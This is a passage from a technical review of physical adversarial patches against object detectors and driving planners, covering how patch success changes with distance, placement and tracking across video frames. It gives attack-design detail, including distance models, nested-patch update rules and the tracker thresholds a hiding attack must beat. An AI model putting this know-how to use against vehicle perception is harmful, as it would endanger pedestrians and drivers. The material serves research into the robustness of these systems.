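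The clearest figures come from *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* by Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024). They designed a patch to work across a wide range of distances and photographed people holding it. The table shows the share of pedestrians that YOLOv5 missed in one of their tests.

| Distance | Optimised patch | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
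| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

At 50 m the detector fails even without the patch, so the patch's perfect score there is meaningless. Cheng and colleagues still include that score in the 76% average they report for these distances. The average for the other seven distances is 72%. At 45 m the detector misses 29% of people without the patch. If it would also miss all of those people with the patch, then the patch hid about half of the people the detector would otherwise have found.

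This patch was also far stronger at 15 to 28 m than at 5 to 9 m, so a patch does not have to get steadily weaker with distance. The detector's lower confidence may have contributed to the success at 15 to 28 m, but the table cannot show this because a person counts as detected whether the confidence is 0.95 or 0.60.

### The 2017 case for not worrying

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues based a general argument on distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They photographed printed adversarial images from different distances and angles, and found that a neural network classified most of the photographs correctly. The same team wrote the October 2017 paper on stop signs and standard detectors.

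Lu and colleagues argued that an adversarial pattern depends on the scale at which the camera sees it. A moving car sees a sign at many scales, so it should misread the sign over only a small range of distances and get most frames right. The conclusion that nobody needs to worry also assumes that a car can cope with a minority of wrong frames. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they thought, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact.

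The patterns tested were small changes to an image, computed without regard to viewing distance. Expectation over transformation takes distance into account. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers and a full adversarial poster to hide a stop sign from YOLOv2 outdoors. The poster worked in 72.5% of frames. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues made stickers that worked when viewed head-on from 5 to 25 m away.

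Those results disprove the general claim, because the detector was wrong in most frames of each stop-sign test. The point about scale has held up better. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built three-dimensional models of real scenes from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each model, and rendered the scene from many positions. The patches came from existing attack methods, each starting from one chosen view. Patches that worked in that view often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles, much as Lu and colleagues had found. Expectation over transformation widened the range when it modelled the geometry of the scene, but the penalties for roughness and unprintable colours did little to widen it.

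Yuan and Zhang also checked the models against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Success rates in the models agreed with the photographs at 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for the usual method of pasting a transformed patch onto an image. The pasting method failed worst in close, oblique views, where it could predict high success for a patch that almost never worked in reality. This matters on a road because the camera's angle to a roadside sign gets steeper as the car approaches. For a sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the angle is about 4 degrees at 40 m and 31 degrees at 5 m. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *AdvSerial*, a study of attacks on roadside cameras, that even minor shifts in angle can cut a patch's success sharply. A test that varies only the distance along a straight line therefore leaves out the change in angle during an approach.

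The assumption about frames is the weakest part of the 2017 argument, because frames are not equally useful to a car. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car records about 76 frames between 40 m and 5 m from a sign:

- 43 frames between 40 and 20 m
- 22 frames between 20 and 10 m
- 11 frames between 10 and 5 m

A patch that works perfectly but only within 10 m spoils 14% of the frames, and by then the car has already had 65 frames in which to detect the sign. A patch that works perfectly until 10 m and then fails spoils 86%, and the correct frames at the end may come too late for the car to stop, depending on its speed and braking distance. So Lu and colleagues were right to ask over what range of distances a pattern works, but whether most frames are correct or wrong does not by itself establish whether the car will stop in time.

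### How far away the tests go

Nearly all the frames in that example lie beyond 10 m. Many physical tests of pedestrian patches stop before that.

In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) printed patches 30 cm square on T-shirts and photographed the wearers in four places, indoors and outdoors. They took 100 pictures of each patch in each of three distance ranges. The best patch hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 53% of the pictures at 2 to 4 m. It did worse at 5 to 7 m, and none of the patches had any effect at 8 to 10 m. They had optimized the best patch against YOLOv2 and one other detector, so poor transfer between detectors cannot explain its failure at long range.

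Tan and colleagues prepared the patch for distance by blurring it more heavily during training the smaller the person was in the image, but the attack still failed at 8 m. They attribute the failure to how small and blurred the patch appears in the pictures, and suggest larger patches as a partial remedy. They also retrained the patch against YOLOv5, a newer detector than YOLOv2, but tested that version only on digital images.

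Some later tests used even shorter distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, reports physical tests at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m with a print 24 cm square, and classes 1.5 m as far range. The patch was strongest at 1 to 1.5 m, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness to distance. With the camera of the stop-sign example, a person 1.7 m tall at 1.5 m would be 1,133 pixels high, too tall for an image of 1,080 pixels. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 m in about three frames. These distances may suit a camera at a doorway, but results from them are almost no evidence of how the patch would perform in driving.

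*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a patch at distances up to 9 m with a phone camera. The detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back, so the patch lost much of its effect. If the detector is also worse at finding unpatched people at 9 m, the patch's true loss is greater than 25 points. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes patches that an attacker can switch with a trigger such as projected light, also reports lower attack success as the camera moves away.

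| Source | Patch | Distances | Effect over distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | stickers on a stop sign | 5–25 m | 60% on average (YOLOv3) |
| Tan and colleagues | 30 × 30 cm, T-shirt | 2–10 m | 53% at 2–4 m, none at 8–10 m |
| Cheng and colleagues | 72 × 50 cm, held | 3.5–50 m | strongest at 15–28 m |
| Cao and colleagues | A4 sheet, chest | 20–0 m | all frames missed inside 4 m |
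| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | 24 × 24 cm, worn | 0.5–1.5 m | strongest at 1–1.5 m |

The methods cannot be ranked because their patches differ too much in size. Cheng and colleagues' sheet has four times the area of Tan and colleagues' print and nearly six times that of an A4 sheet. But size alone does not explain the difference in range. Cheng and colleagues also printed patterns from other attacks, and two of them, NAP and T-SEA, averaged only 19% and 42% under comparable conditions.

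### Simulating air, lens and sensor

Cheng and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of patches at long range to attackers optimising them on unrealistic images of distant patches, and to the same pattern having to meet different requirements at near and far distances. Their full-distance attack includes a remedy for each problem.

The remedy for unrealistic pictures is a distance model, which takes a close-up picture and calculates how the same scene would look from d metres away. It begins with the air. Light from the object fades with distance while scattered skylight takes its place:

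I_d = I · e^(−βd) + S · (1 − e^(−βd))

I is the close-up image, S is the colour of the sky near the horizon, and β is a decay rate that depends on the dust and moisture in the air. At distance d, haze multiplies the difference between any two colours on the patch by e^(−βd), so the whole pattern fades evenly.

By a rule of thumb from meteorology, β is 3.9 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 10 km, a patch 40 m away keeps about 98% of its contrast, whereas in fog with a visibility of 200 m it keeps about 46%. Haze should therefore have little effect in clear weather at the distances where these detectors work.

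The model next simulates the camera. Most cameras have a filter in front of the sensor that blurs the light slightly, because a sensor that samples fine detail too coarsely records false patterns (moiré). The model simulates this filter by averaging over a small disc around each pixel. Each sensor cell then averages the light that falls on it, which the model simulates by averaging over a square. To shrink a picture from l₀ to l_d pixels high, the model spaces the squares x = l₀/l_d original pixels apart and widens both the disc and the square in proportion to x. For a pedestrian who is 400 pixels high in the close-up and 40 in the distant view, x is 10, and each final pixel summarises a block of roughly 10 by 10 original ones. The blurring has to come before the shrinking, because the opposite order would produce moiré that the real filter prevents.

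The last part imitates the camera's software with eight adjustments, among them sharpening, contrast, saturation and colour temperature.

Cheng and colleagues report 15 learned parameters, though their appendix lists 18: five for the air, two for the blur and eleven for the software. Either number is tiny for a learned model, so a small dataset was enough. They printed 45 training images and 9 test images, photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 m on five days, and adjusted the parameters until the model's output matched the photographs as closely as possible.

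On the test images, the model's error stayed near 0.11 at every distance. Plain shrinking and a set of small neural networks, one trained for each distance, both began at about the same error but rose to 0.16 as distance increased. Removing the software, camera and air parts one after another raised the model's average error to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. The air part seems to help about as much as the others, which is surprising because haze has little effect at 40 m in clear weather. Either the air was hazy on those days, or the fitted parameters also accounted for colour shifts with other causes.

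### The conflict between near and far

To compute the patch, Cheng and colleagues paste it onto close-up pictures of pedestrians, pass the pedestrians through the distance model, and place them on new backgrounds. Each batch shows pedestrians at several distances. The loss sums the average confidence and average IoU of the boxes that correctly detect the person over all these distances.

With the distance model in place, a patch that did well near the camera tended to do badly far away, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because both views depend on the patch's broad shapes. In a near view, the detector also receives the patch's fine texture, and the optimisation can use both. In a far view, only the broad shapes remain. If the two views need different broad shapes, improving the patch for one makes it worse for the other.

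Their solution reserves the coarse pattern for far views and leaves the fine texture to near ones. One part of it, multi-scale cropping, uses smaller cuttings of the patch for near views. A small cutting contains little of the overall design, so the near views have less influence on it. The other part splits the optimisation into two stages. The first stage uses more distant views and settles the broad shapes. The second uses more near views, with an extra penalty:

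Σ_b σ_b · ‖ B_b(ξ₁) − B_b(ξ₂) ‖²

ξ₁ is the finished patch from the first stage, ξ₂ is the patch still under change, B_b blurs a patch by an amount b, and σ_b is a weight that is larger for stronger blurs. Two patches that differ only in fine texture look alike after blurring and incur almost no penalty. The second stage can therefore add texture freely but pays for moving the broad shapes. (The nested patch of Zhao and colleagues divides the work by area instead.)

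There is less evidence for the conflict than for the distance model. Cheng and colleagues computed two patches without the split, using the same settings but different random starting patterns. One did better near the camera and the other did better far away. They averaged 56% and 43% in simulation, compared with 73% for a patch computed with the split. These results fit the explanation, but there were only two runs, and an optimisation that gets stuck in different places could produce similar results. A direct test would measure whether the near and far views push the coarse pattern in opposite directions.

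### The outdoor results

For the main physical test, Cheng and colleagues used a phone to photograph people holding a printed sheet of 72 by 50 cm at 3.5, 6, 12, 18, 24, 32 and 41 m. They chose 41 m as the limit because detectors became unreliable beyond it even without a patch. At each distance they took about 30 pictures in each of three trials, with a new person and place for every trial. The target was YOLOv5, and an attack counted as a success if no box with a confidence of at least 0.5 had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person.

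| Patch | Average success |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Without distance model or split | 22% |
| With distance model only | 65% |
| With distance model and split | 74% |

The distance model accounts for most of the improvement. The split added 9 points in the outdoor comparison, but two simulated patches that differed only in their starting pattern were 13 points apart, so the outdoor result does not establish how much the split helps. The simulated gain, from 56% or 43% to 73%, is better evidence for the split.

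Cheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use stronger random changes instead of modelling the physics. They increased the random variation in colour and noise in an older method, Adv-Tshirt. Average success fell from 22% at the original strength to 10% at three times that strength and 8% at ten times, little better than random blocks. Distance changes a patch in a regular way, removing fine detail and shifting its colours towards that of the sky. Stronger random noise doesn't reproduce these changes, and it forces the pattern to withstand many disturbances that never occur. The test varied only colour and noise, so it doesn't show how well random blurring of the right strength would work.

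The simulation also predicted the outdoor results well. The full-distance patch scored 73% in simulation and 74% outdoors, while the Adv-Tshirt patch scored 28% in simulation and 22% outdoors. With two other phones, the full-distance patch averaged 68% and 72%, so the fitted camera parameters do not seem to limit it to one device.

The patch computed on YOLOv5 averaged 63% on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector that combines several feature maps, and 49% on YOLOv8, but only between 26% and 34% on the other four detectors. Cheng and colleagues then computed a patch on two versions of Mask R-CNN together. It averaged 74% and 71% on those two and between 75% and 87% on five detectors that were not used to compute it. One of the five was YOLOv5, on which it averaged 79%, more than the patch computed on YOLOv5 itself. Random blocks reached 19% on one of the five, a RetinaNet with a transformer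 backbone, and less than 10% on the rest. An attacker without access to the target detector can therefore keep a patch effective over a long range, at least against detectors from 2023 and earlier.

Clothing covered in the pattern worked about as well against YOLOv5 as the held sheet, reaching 76% from the front and back and 61% from the side. An older adversarial outfit reached 37% and about 46%, respectively. But the 76% fell to 38% when any overlapping box counted as a detection, because the detector drew boxes around small human-like figures in the pattern. Cheng and colleagues, who ran both counts, argue that the real person went undetected, but a car might still brake for such a box. Clothing computed for Deformable DETR and RetinaNet had no such figures and lost only 3 and 6 points under the stricter count. The held sheet has no published results under that count, so its 74% against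 YOLOv5 might drop by a similar amount.

The experiment involved five people, and pedestrians rarely carry a 72 cm tall board in front of their bodies on a road. It used phone cameras, whose pictures may differ from a car camera's in resolution, focal length and processing. Nobody drove during the experiment, so the still photographs of a standing person contain no blur from a car's movement. Thirty separate pictures at each distance also cannot show whether misses would be consecutive in a video or alternate with detections.

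## Where the patch sits and which part acts at each distance

Papers on adversarial patches use the word "placement" for three choices. The first is the patch's position in the world, which can be on the target object, beside it, or on something else, such as another vehicle. The second is its position in the image, which testers often state relative to the box around the object, for example in the centre of the box and half as wide. The third is which region of the pattern acts at each distance. For example, a designer can make the middle of the patch act on a nearby camera and the whole patch on a distant one.

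Stickers on a stop sign cover the same share of the sign at every distance. A patch that is nearer to or farther from the camera than its target shifts relative to the target as the car moves. Suppose the camera from the stop-sign example faces a pedestrian 30 m straight ahead, and the patch is on the back of a parked car 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side. The patch appears 100 pixels to the side of the pedestrian, who is 57 pixels tall. After the camera moves 15 m forward, the patch is 400 pixels to the side and the pedestrian is 113 pixels tall. The gap has grown from 1.8 to 3.5 times the pedestrian's height.

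### The nested patch

Cheng and colleagues gave far views the broad shapes of a patch and near views its fine texture. Zhao and colleagues had earlier divided a patch by area, in the poster that YOLOv3 takes for a stop sign. Their computation changes the poster a little at a time, and each step runs as follows:

1. Put the poster into a scene at some size S.
2. Find the cell of the 52 by 52 grid that contains the poster's centre.
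3. Read the box confidence and class scores at that cell and compute the loss, which is small if the cell reports a confident stop sign.
4. Compare S with a threshold S_thres. If the poster is small, treat the scene as a long-distance view and change the whole poster. If it is large, treat the scene as a short-distance view and change only the centre.

In symbols, the last step is

ξ ← clip(ξ + ε·g) if S ≤ S_thres
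ξ ← clip(ξ + ε·M_c ⊙ g) if S > S_thres

where ξ is the poster and ε is the size of the step. For every colour value, g is +1 or −1, whichever lowers the loss. The mask M_c is 1 in the centre of the poster and 0 elsewhere, and "clip" keeps the colours between 0 and 255.

The grid is the one used by the head for small objects, which the attack targets at every distance. In a distant view, the whole poster takes up a few pixels around one cell. In a close view, it spreads over many cells, and Zhao and colleagues assume that only its central area affects the cell they target. The centre alone therefore has to make that head detect a stop sign.

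The attacker has to recompute the cell for each frame because the poster moves in the image. With the example camera and a 416-pixel input, a poster 3 m to the right of the camera's path lies in column 29 of the grid at 25 m and in column 39 at 6 m. At 6 m, a loss still tied to column 29 would reward detecting a stop sign on empty road.

The small-object head suits close views of the poster at low input resolution, but not at full resolution. A grid of 52 by 52 cells implies a 416-pixel input. At that resolution, the example camera would show the 60 cm poster 5 pixels wide at 25 m and 22 pixels wide at 6 m, and both sizes best fit the small-object head's anchors. At full resolution, the poster would be 100 pixels wide at 6 m and would best fit an anchor of the large-object head. The attack would then need the small-object head to report a detection that its training discourages. This might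 still work, because the attack's loss has no term for box size, so a small false stop sign in the middle of the poster would satisfy it.

The two regions are not fully separate, because the update rule lets close views change only the centre but lets distant views change the whole poster. Zhao and colleagues say that the two areas should not interfere with each other, so the optimisation presumably has to find a centre that works at both distances. They measured how much realistic scenes and the feature-interference loss each contributed to their hiding attack, but they published no comparison between a nested poster and an ordinary one. The poster's range is good evidence that the complete method works, but without that comparison it is only weak evidence that the nesting is the reason.

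### Opposite trends with distance

Zhao and colleagues measured both attacks outdoors with phone cameras. They moved the camera through one 5 m stretch at a time, from 5 to 25 m away, at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees to the sign, on one cloudy day and one sunny day. The hiding stickers were not nested and covered 20 to 25% of a real stop sign.

Averaged over the four angles, the stickers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m and 70% at 10 to 15 m, and the rate kept falling as the camera came closer. The poster worked best at close range. On the cloudy day, it produced a false stop sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m at every angle, and in more than 70% at 10 to 15 m for angles up to 45 degrees. On the sunny day, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 m, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to light reflecting off the print.

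They attribute the stickers' trend to the detector recognising a sign more reliably from nearby, and the poster's trend to the loss of detail at long distances and wide angles. Both explanations are consistent with the detector's confidence falling with distance, which makes it easier to hide an object and harder to make a false one appear.

Zhao and colleagues also filmed the sign without stickers, which allows a partial check. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed it.

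| Distance | Head-on | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 20–25 m | 7% | 16% | 10% | 28% |

At 20 to 25 m, the detector missed the clean sign in 15% of frames on average. If it would also have missed the stickered sign in all of those frames, the stickers hid about 87% of the signs it would otherwise have found. The same correction gives 70% at 10 to 15 m, so misses of the clean sign account for very little of the trend. Lower confidence in signs the detector still found could account for the rest, but Zhao and colleagues report detection rates and not confidences, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

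An appearing attack needs only one candidate box, so it should be easier than a hiding attack, and it was when viewed head-on. On the cloudy day, the appearing attack's poster succeeded in over 80% of frames up to 25 m, while the hiding attack's stickers averaged 60% at 5 to 25 m. At long distances and at wide angles, the stickers did better than the poster. Needing only one candidate helps little if the poster is so small or foreshortened that no candidate gets enough detail to score highly. A change of detection head probably didn't cause either trend, because with a 416-pixel input and a view as wide as the example camera's, the small-object head fits a stop sign best throughout this range.

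The stickers also worked better at wide angles, with 83% success at 60 degrees. The clean sign was harder to detect there too, but the detector missed it in only 9% of frames, compared with 2% head-on. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues photographed T-shirt patches from all around the wearer at 2 m, all the patches got weaker as the angle changed. One of them hid the wearer in 70% of pictures from directly in front. At 60 degrees, a flat sign and its stickers both appear half as wide, so the stickers still cover the same share of the sign. When a person turns sideways, the patch goes out of view but the person is still recognisable.

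In road tests, Zhao and colleagues started 25 m from the sign and either drove past it on a straight road or turned left at a crossroads. The table shows how often each attack worked.

| Attack and speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

The stickers again did better far away and the poster close up. Speed made little difference to the stickers. A passenger aimed the camera at the sign while recording, which may have kept the sign nearer the middle of the picture than a camera fixed to the car would have.

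Two attacks with the same average success rate can therefore fail at opposite ends of the approach. Zhao and colleagues argue that each attack is strong at the distances where it needs to be. If the detector finds a real stop sign only at 10 m, the car may not have time to stop, whereas a false sign detected at 10 m can still make it brake.

### Repeating the pattern at several scales

A nested patch divides distance into only two ranges. A self-similar patch, whose parts resemble the whole, extends the idea to more ranges. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*, a 2026 paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, uses self-similarity to keep a patch effective across scales.

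A patch that contains smaller copies of itself could work at several distances, because halving both the width of a pattern and its distance from the camera leaves its size in the image unchanged. If the central half of the patch is a smaller copy of the whole, the camera sees the same pattern at the same size from the full distance and from half of it. A third copy, a quarter as wide, extends this to a quarter of the distance. With the example camera, a 60 cm patch at 20 m, its central 30 cm at 10 m, and its central 15 cm at 5 m are all 30 pixels wide.

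The match is imperfect because the close-up view also contains everything around the central copy, and the small copies blur into a few pixels in the distant view. Repetition also limits the designer, because a change to one copy has to appear in all of them. In a nested patch, the centre and the surrounding area can look completely different, although the centre still affects how the patch looks from a distance.

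*Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* adds simulated blur for distant views. It defines two measures, Local Patch Shift and Embedded Boundary Gap, to analyse how changes to one part affect the optimisation of the whole. The paper reports high success rates in digital tests, and robustness to lighting, motion and viewing angle in simulated and physical tests.

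It also notes that at close range the camera may capture only part of the patch. Self-similarity should help, since a fragment can still contain a complete small copy. However, a forward-facing car camera keeps a roadside patch fully in frame until the car is very close. The example camera begins to cut off a 60 cm poster, 3 m to the side, about 3.4 m before reaching it, or a quarter of a second at 50 km/h. Doubling the focal length increases that distance to about 7 m. On a road, vehicles and poles that block part of the view are probably a bigger problem than the edge of the picture.

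Patches can lose strength at close range even without cropping. *MVPatch* (2023) compared several patches worn by volunteers in 3,984 pictures taken at 1 to 4 m. The paper's own patch and AdvPatch were strongest at 1 m, with success rates of 72% and 63%. A natural-looking patch and AdvTexture, a pattern that covers whole garments, were strongest at 2 m and weaker at shorter and longer distances. These distances are very short for driving, but the results show that the best distance depends on the pattern. A printed patch must use the same pattern at every distance, while a screen can change the pattern as the car approaches.

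### Patches that do not touch the object

A patch can affect an object it does not cover because each output of a detector depends on a region of the image, called its receptive field, that extends beyond the object's edges. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) used this to attack objects through small areas of the background. Its changes were too faint for people to notice, so they were not adversarial patches in the usual sense, but the mechanism is the same. The receptive fields for nearby objects overlap, so one background area can disturb several detections. The paper also measured the gap between the altered area and the object in units of the object's longest edge, so the number does not change with image resolution.

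Lee and Kolter claimed in 2019 that their patch, placed anywhere in an image, could make YOLOv3 miss every object, even those far from the patch. They suggested that a well-designed sign on a pavement could hide every pedestrian, car and street sign from a self-driving car.

The paper's measurements support a weaker claim than its conclusion, which refers to a drop in mean average precision from 55.4% to single digits. At the confidence threshold that gives 55.4%, the printable patch reduced the score to 13.8%. The single-digit result, 7.2%, comes from a higher threshold, at which the unattacked detector scored 40.9%. The classes that the detector still handled best under attack also make the pavement scenario less convincing. These were people at the higher threshold, with an average precision of 23%, and cars at the two lower thresholds, with 30% and 35%.

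The patch was also large, at 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image. With the example camera, a sign 1 m wide would appear that size only between 2.7 and 1.8 m away, and a billboard 3 m wide would do so between about 8 and 5 m away.

Lee and Kolter then printed a patch and tested it in front of a webcam. It affected distant objects less. When the patch was at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to hide those objects, and it still failed against objects detected with high enough confidence. It hid moving objects provided that the patch itself stayed still, but a roadside patch always moves in the view of a moving car's camera.

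Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, examined how far a patch can be from an object and still affect its detection. They made a patch with Lee and Kolter's method and tested it on one indoor scene with a few objects, including a cup, a bottle and a tennis racket. They inserted the patch digitally at many points and recorded YOLOv3's confidence score for the racket. The patch stopped working when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box.

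Schack and colleagues say that the 400-pixel reach depends on the patch's size, the resolution and the object. Their camera recorded at 720p, and by default the patch was a quarter of the image's width. If they used the full 1,280-pixel frame, the patch was 320 pixels wide and its reach was about 1.25 times its width.

If that ratio holds elsewhere, it reconciles the two papers. A patch of 80 to 120 pixels that reaches 1.25 widths to either side spans 280 to 420 pixels. In Lee and Kolter's 416-pixel images, a patch could therefore land almost anywhere and still have most of the objects within reach. On a street, a sign 1 m wide would affect objects up to roughly 1.25 m from its edge, if they were about as far from the camera as the sign. A sign would have to be 2.4 m wide to affect a pedestrian 3 m from its edge. These figures are extrapolated from one patch and one tennis racket, so the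 exact values deserve little trust, but neither paper gives any reason to expect a small sign to stop a car from detecting objects across a whole street.

Schack and colleagues also found that the printed patch still worked when turned to the side or tilted back by up to about 40 degrees, but stopped working when rotated more than 20 degrees in the image plane. Lee and Kolter's training had included rotations of up to 10 degrees in the image plane and 5 degrees about the other two axes. The 20-degree limit hardly matters for an upright sign, because cars seldom lean that far. The 40-degree limit matters only at the end of an approach, since a sign 3 m to the side and facing along the road reaches that angle when it is 3.6 m ahead of the camera.

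Strong light was a bigger problem. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch stopped working once the picture became overexposed. A digital copy kept working at every brightness, so digital tests of position and size don't show this failure.

### Sizing and positioning a patch by the object's box

Researchers who work on recorded images must choose where to paste the patch and how large to make it. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) lists where earlier attacks placed their patches. DPatch goes in the upper left corner of the image and AdvPatch in the centre of the object. Eykholt and colleagues' two stickers go in the centres of the object's upper and lower halves, and another attack covers seven fixed parts of the human body.

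Zhu and colleagues let the optimisation choose instead. They describe the patched area as a set of ten rectangles and minimise

L_attack + λ₁·Σ w_j h_j + λ₂·‖t‖₂

Here w_j and h_j are the width and height of rectangle j, t is the texture that the attack adds inside the rectangles, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The second term keeps the area small, and the third keeps the texture close to the original picture. The attack softens the edges of each rectangle so that a small shift causes a small change in the loss. With sharp edges, the optimiser would get no useful signal about which way to move the rectangle. The attack alternates between adjusting the rectangles and adjusting the texture.

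The loss is a weighted sum over all the boxes that could be detected as the object, because using only the highest score would make the rectangles' positions unstable. Boxes that overlap the object better get more weight.

The method computes a new set of rectangles for each image, so their positions could change between successive video frames, but a printed sticker on a car cannot move to match. Zhu and colleagues took their frames from a driving-video collection but picked only large, unobstructed objects that every detector in the study already found. They argue that this makes the attack harder. This selection also excludes the small and partly hidden objects that a camera sees during most of an ordinary approach.

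In *Off the Rails* (2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues used a fixed rule to place patches when attacking end-to-end planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. For each scene, they project the known three-dimensional boxes of the surrounding vehicles into the front camera's image. They choose the nearest car, bus or lorry that is 5 to 10 m away and at least 50 pixels across on its shorter side. They centre the patch on that vehicle's box and make it half the box's height and width, so that it covers a quarter of the area.

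The table compares the planners' collision rates in simulation.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patch hardly changes the collision rates, so for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug the pattern clearly matters. (The paper's "attack success rate" is much less informative, because any fall in the driving score counts as a success. Random patches achieve 42 to 55% on that measure and optimised ones 51 to 69%.)

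The placement rule makes the attack look easier than it would be on a road. Bouzidi and colleagues leave out every scene without a suitable vehicle at 5 to 10 m, so the table's collision rates cover only scenes where the attacker already has a good position. At 50 km/h, a driver who keeps a two-second gap is 28 m behind the vehicle ahead. A gap of 5 to 10 m is typical of a queue or a car park, and a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h crosses that range in about a third of a second. They also computed a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on the same scenes, whereas a real attacker would have to print the patch before seeing the scenes.

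Tying the patch to the box also changes its physical size from scene to scene. On the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, a patch half the width and height of the box is 90 by 75 cm. On a bus 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, it is 125 by 150 cm. When a vehicle is seen at an angle, the box includes its side as well as its back, so the centre may fall on a corner or a window, where nobody could fix a flat sheet. The random rotation and shearing during the optimisation vary the patch's appearance but do not attach it to a surface.

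Other studies hold different things constant, as the next table shows.

| Source | Position | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, stickers | on the stop sign | 20–25% of the sign |
| Zhao and colleagues, poster | on its own stand | 60 × 60 cm |
| Lee and Kolter | anywhere in the image | 80–120 px of 416 |
| Schack and colleagues | anywhere outside the objects | 10–30% of image width |
| Zhu and colleagues (2021) | chosen for each image | as small as possible |
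| Bouzidi and colleagues | centre of the nearest vehicle's box | half its height and width |

A printed patch has a fixed physical size, so one attached to the target covers the same share of it at any distance. This is why Zhao and colleagues could choose the size of their stickers digitally. In 10,000 simulated views for each size, the success rate was about 90% when the stickers covered 20% of the sign and about 97% when they covered 25%. A patch defined as a share of the image has no fixed physical size. To stay a quarter of the image's width with the example camera, it would have to be 2.4 m wide at a distance of 5 m and 9.6 m wide at 20 m.

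## Keeping an object hidden across video frames

Most published success rates for patches are averages over separate pictures or frames, but a car's software seldom acts on a single frame. The detector's output usually passes through a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object from frame to frame, before it reaches the software that plans the car's path. The tracker ignores objects that appear only briefly and keeps a record of objects that the detector misses for a moment. Two patches that hide a pedestrian in the same number of frames can therefore have different effects, depending on how the misses are spaced.

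### Measures of persistence

Let m_t be 1 if the detector misses the object in frame t and 0 if it finds it. Papers on patches usually report one of the following, and readers easily take one for another:

- Frame success rate: the share of frames in which the attack works. For a hiding attack over N frames, this is (m_1 + … + m_N) / N.
- Longest run: the largest number of consecutive frames in which the attack works.
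- Track status: whether the tracker holds a track of the object at a given moment.

If a patch has a frame success rate of 90% over 60 frames, the detector still finds the object in six frames, and the longest run of misses can be anywhere from 8 to 54 frames, depending on where those six fall. Whether a tracker keeps the object depends on the runs of detections and misses, the tracker's settings, and where the boxes lie in the image, because the tracker has to match each new box to an old object. Zhao and colleagues reported frame success rates for their drives past a stop sign, while Cao and colleagues reported a longest run of 69 frames for P3A. Neither number is enough to work out whether a tracker would have kept the object.

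### How a tracker starts and drops tracks

The common design is tracking by detection. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, describe the version used in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. For every new frame, the tracker works through these steps:

1. Prediction. Each track contains an estimate of the object's position and velocity. From these the tracker calculates where the object's box should be in the new frame.
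2. Matching. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the boxes the detector has just found, usually by IoU, and picks the best overall pairing. It rejects pairs that overlap too little.
3. Update. If a track has a match, the tracker corrects its position and velocity. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the new measurement and gives more weight to whichever it expects to be more accurate.
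4. Creation and deletion. An unmatched detection becomes a track only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames. A track without a match continues along its predicted path, and the tracker deletes it after R consecutive frames without one.

Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, H is 6 and R is 60, so a new object gets a track after a fifth of a second and a lost object keeps its track for two seconds. Jia and colleagues add that deployed systems tend to use smaller values, and they also tested H = 2 with R = 5. In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) give 30 frames as the typical time before a lost track is deleted.

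If an object has no track yet, a hiding attack only has to prevent H detections in a row. Once the object has a track, the attack has to cause R misses in a row. An appearing attack has to succeed H times in a row, after which the tracker keeps the false object for up to R frames even if the patch stops working.

### Six detections in sixty frames

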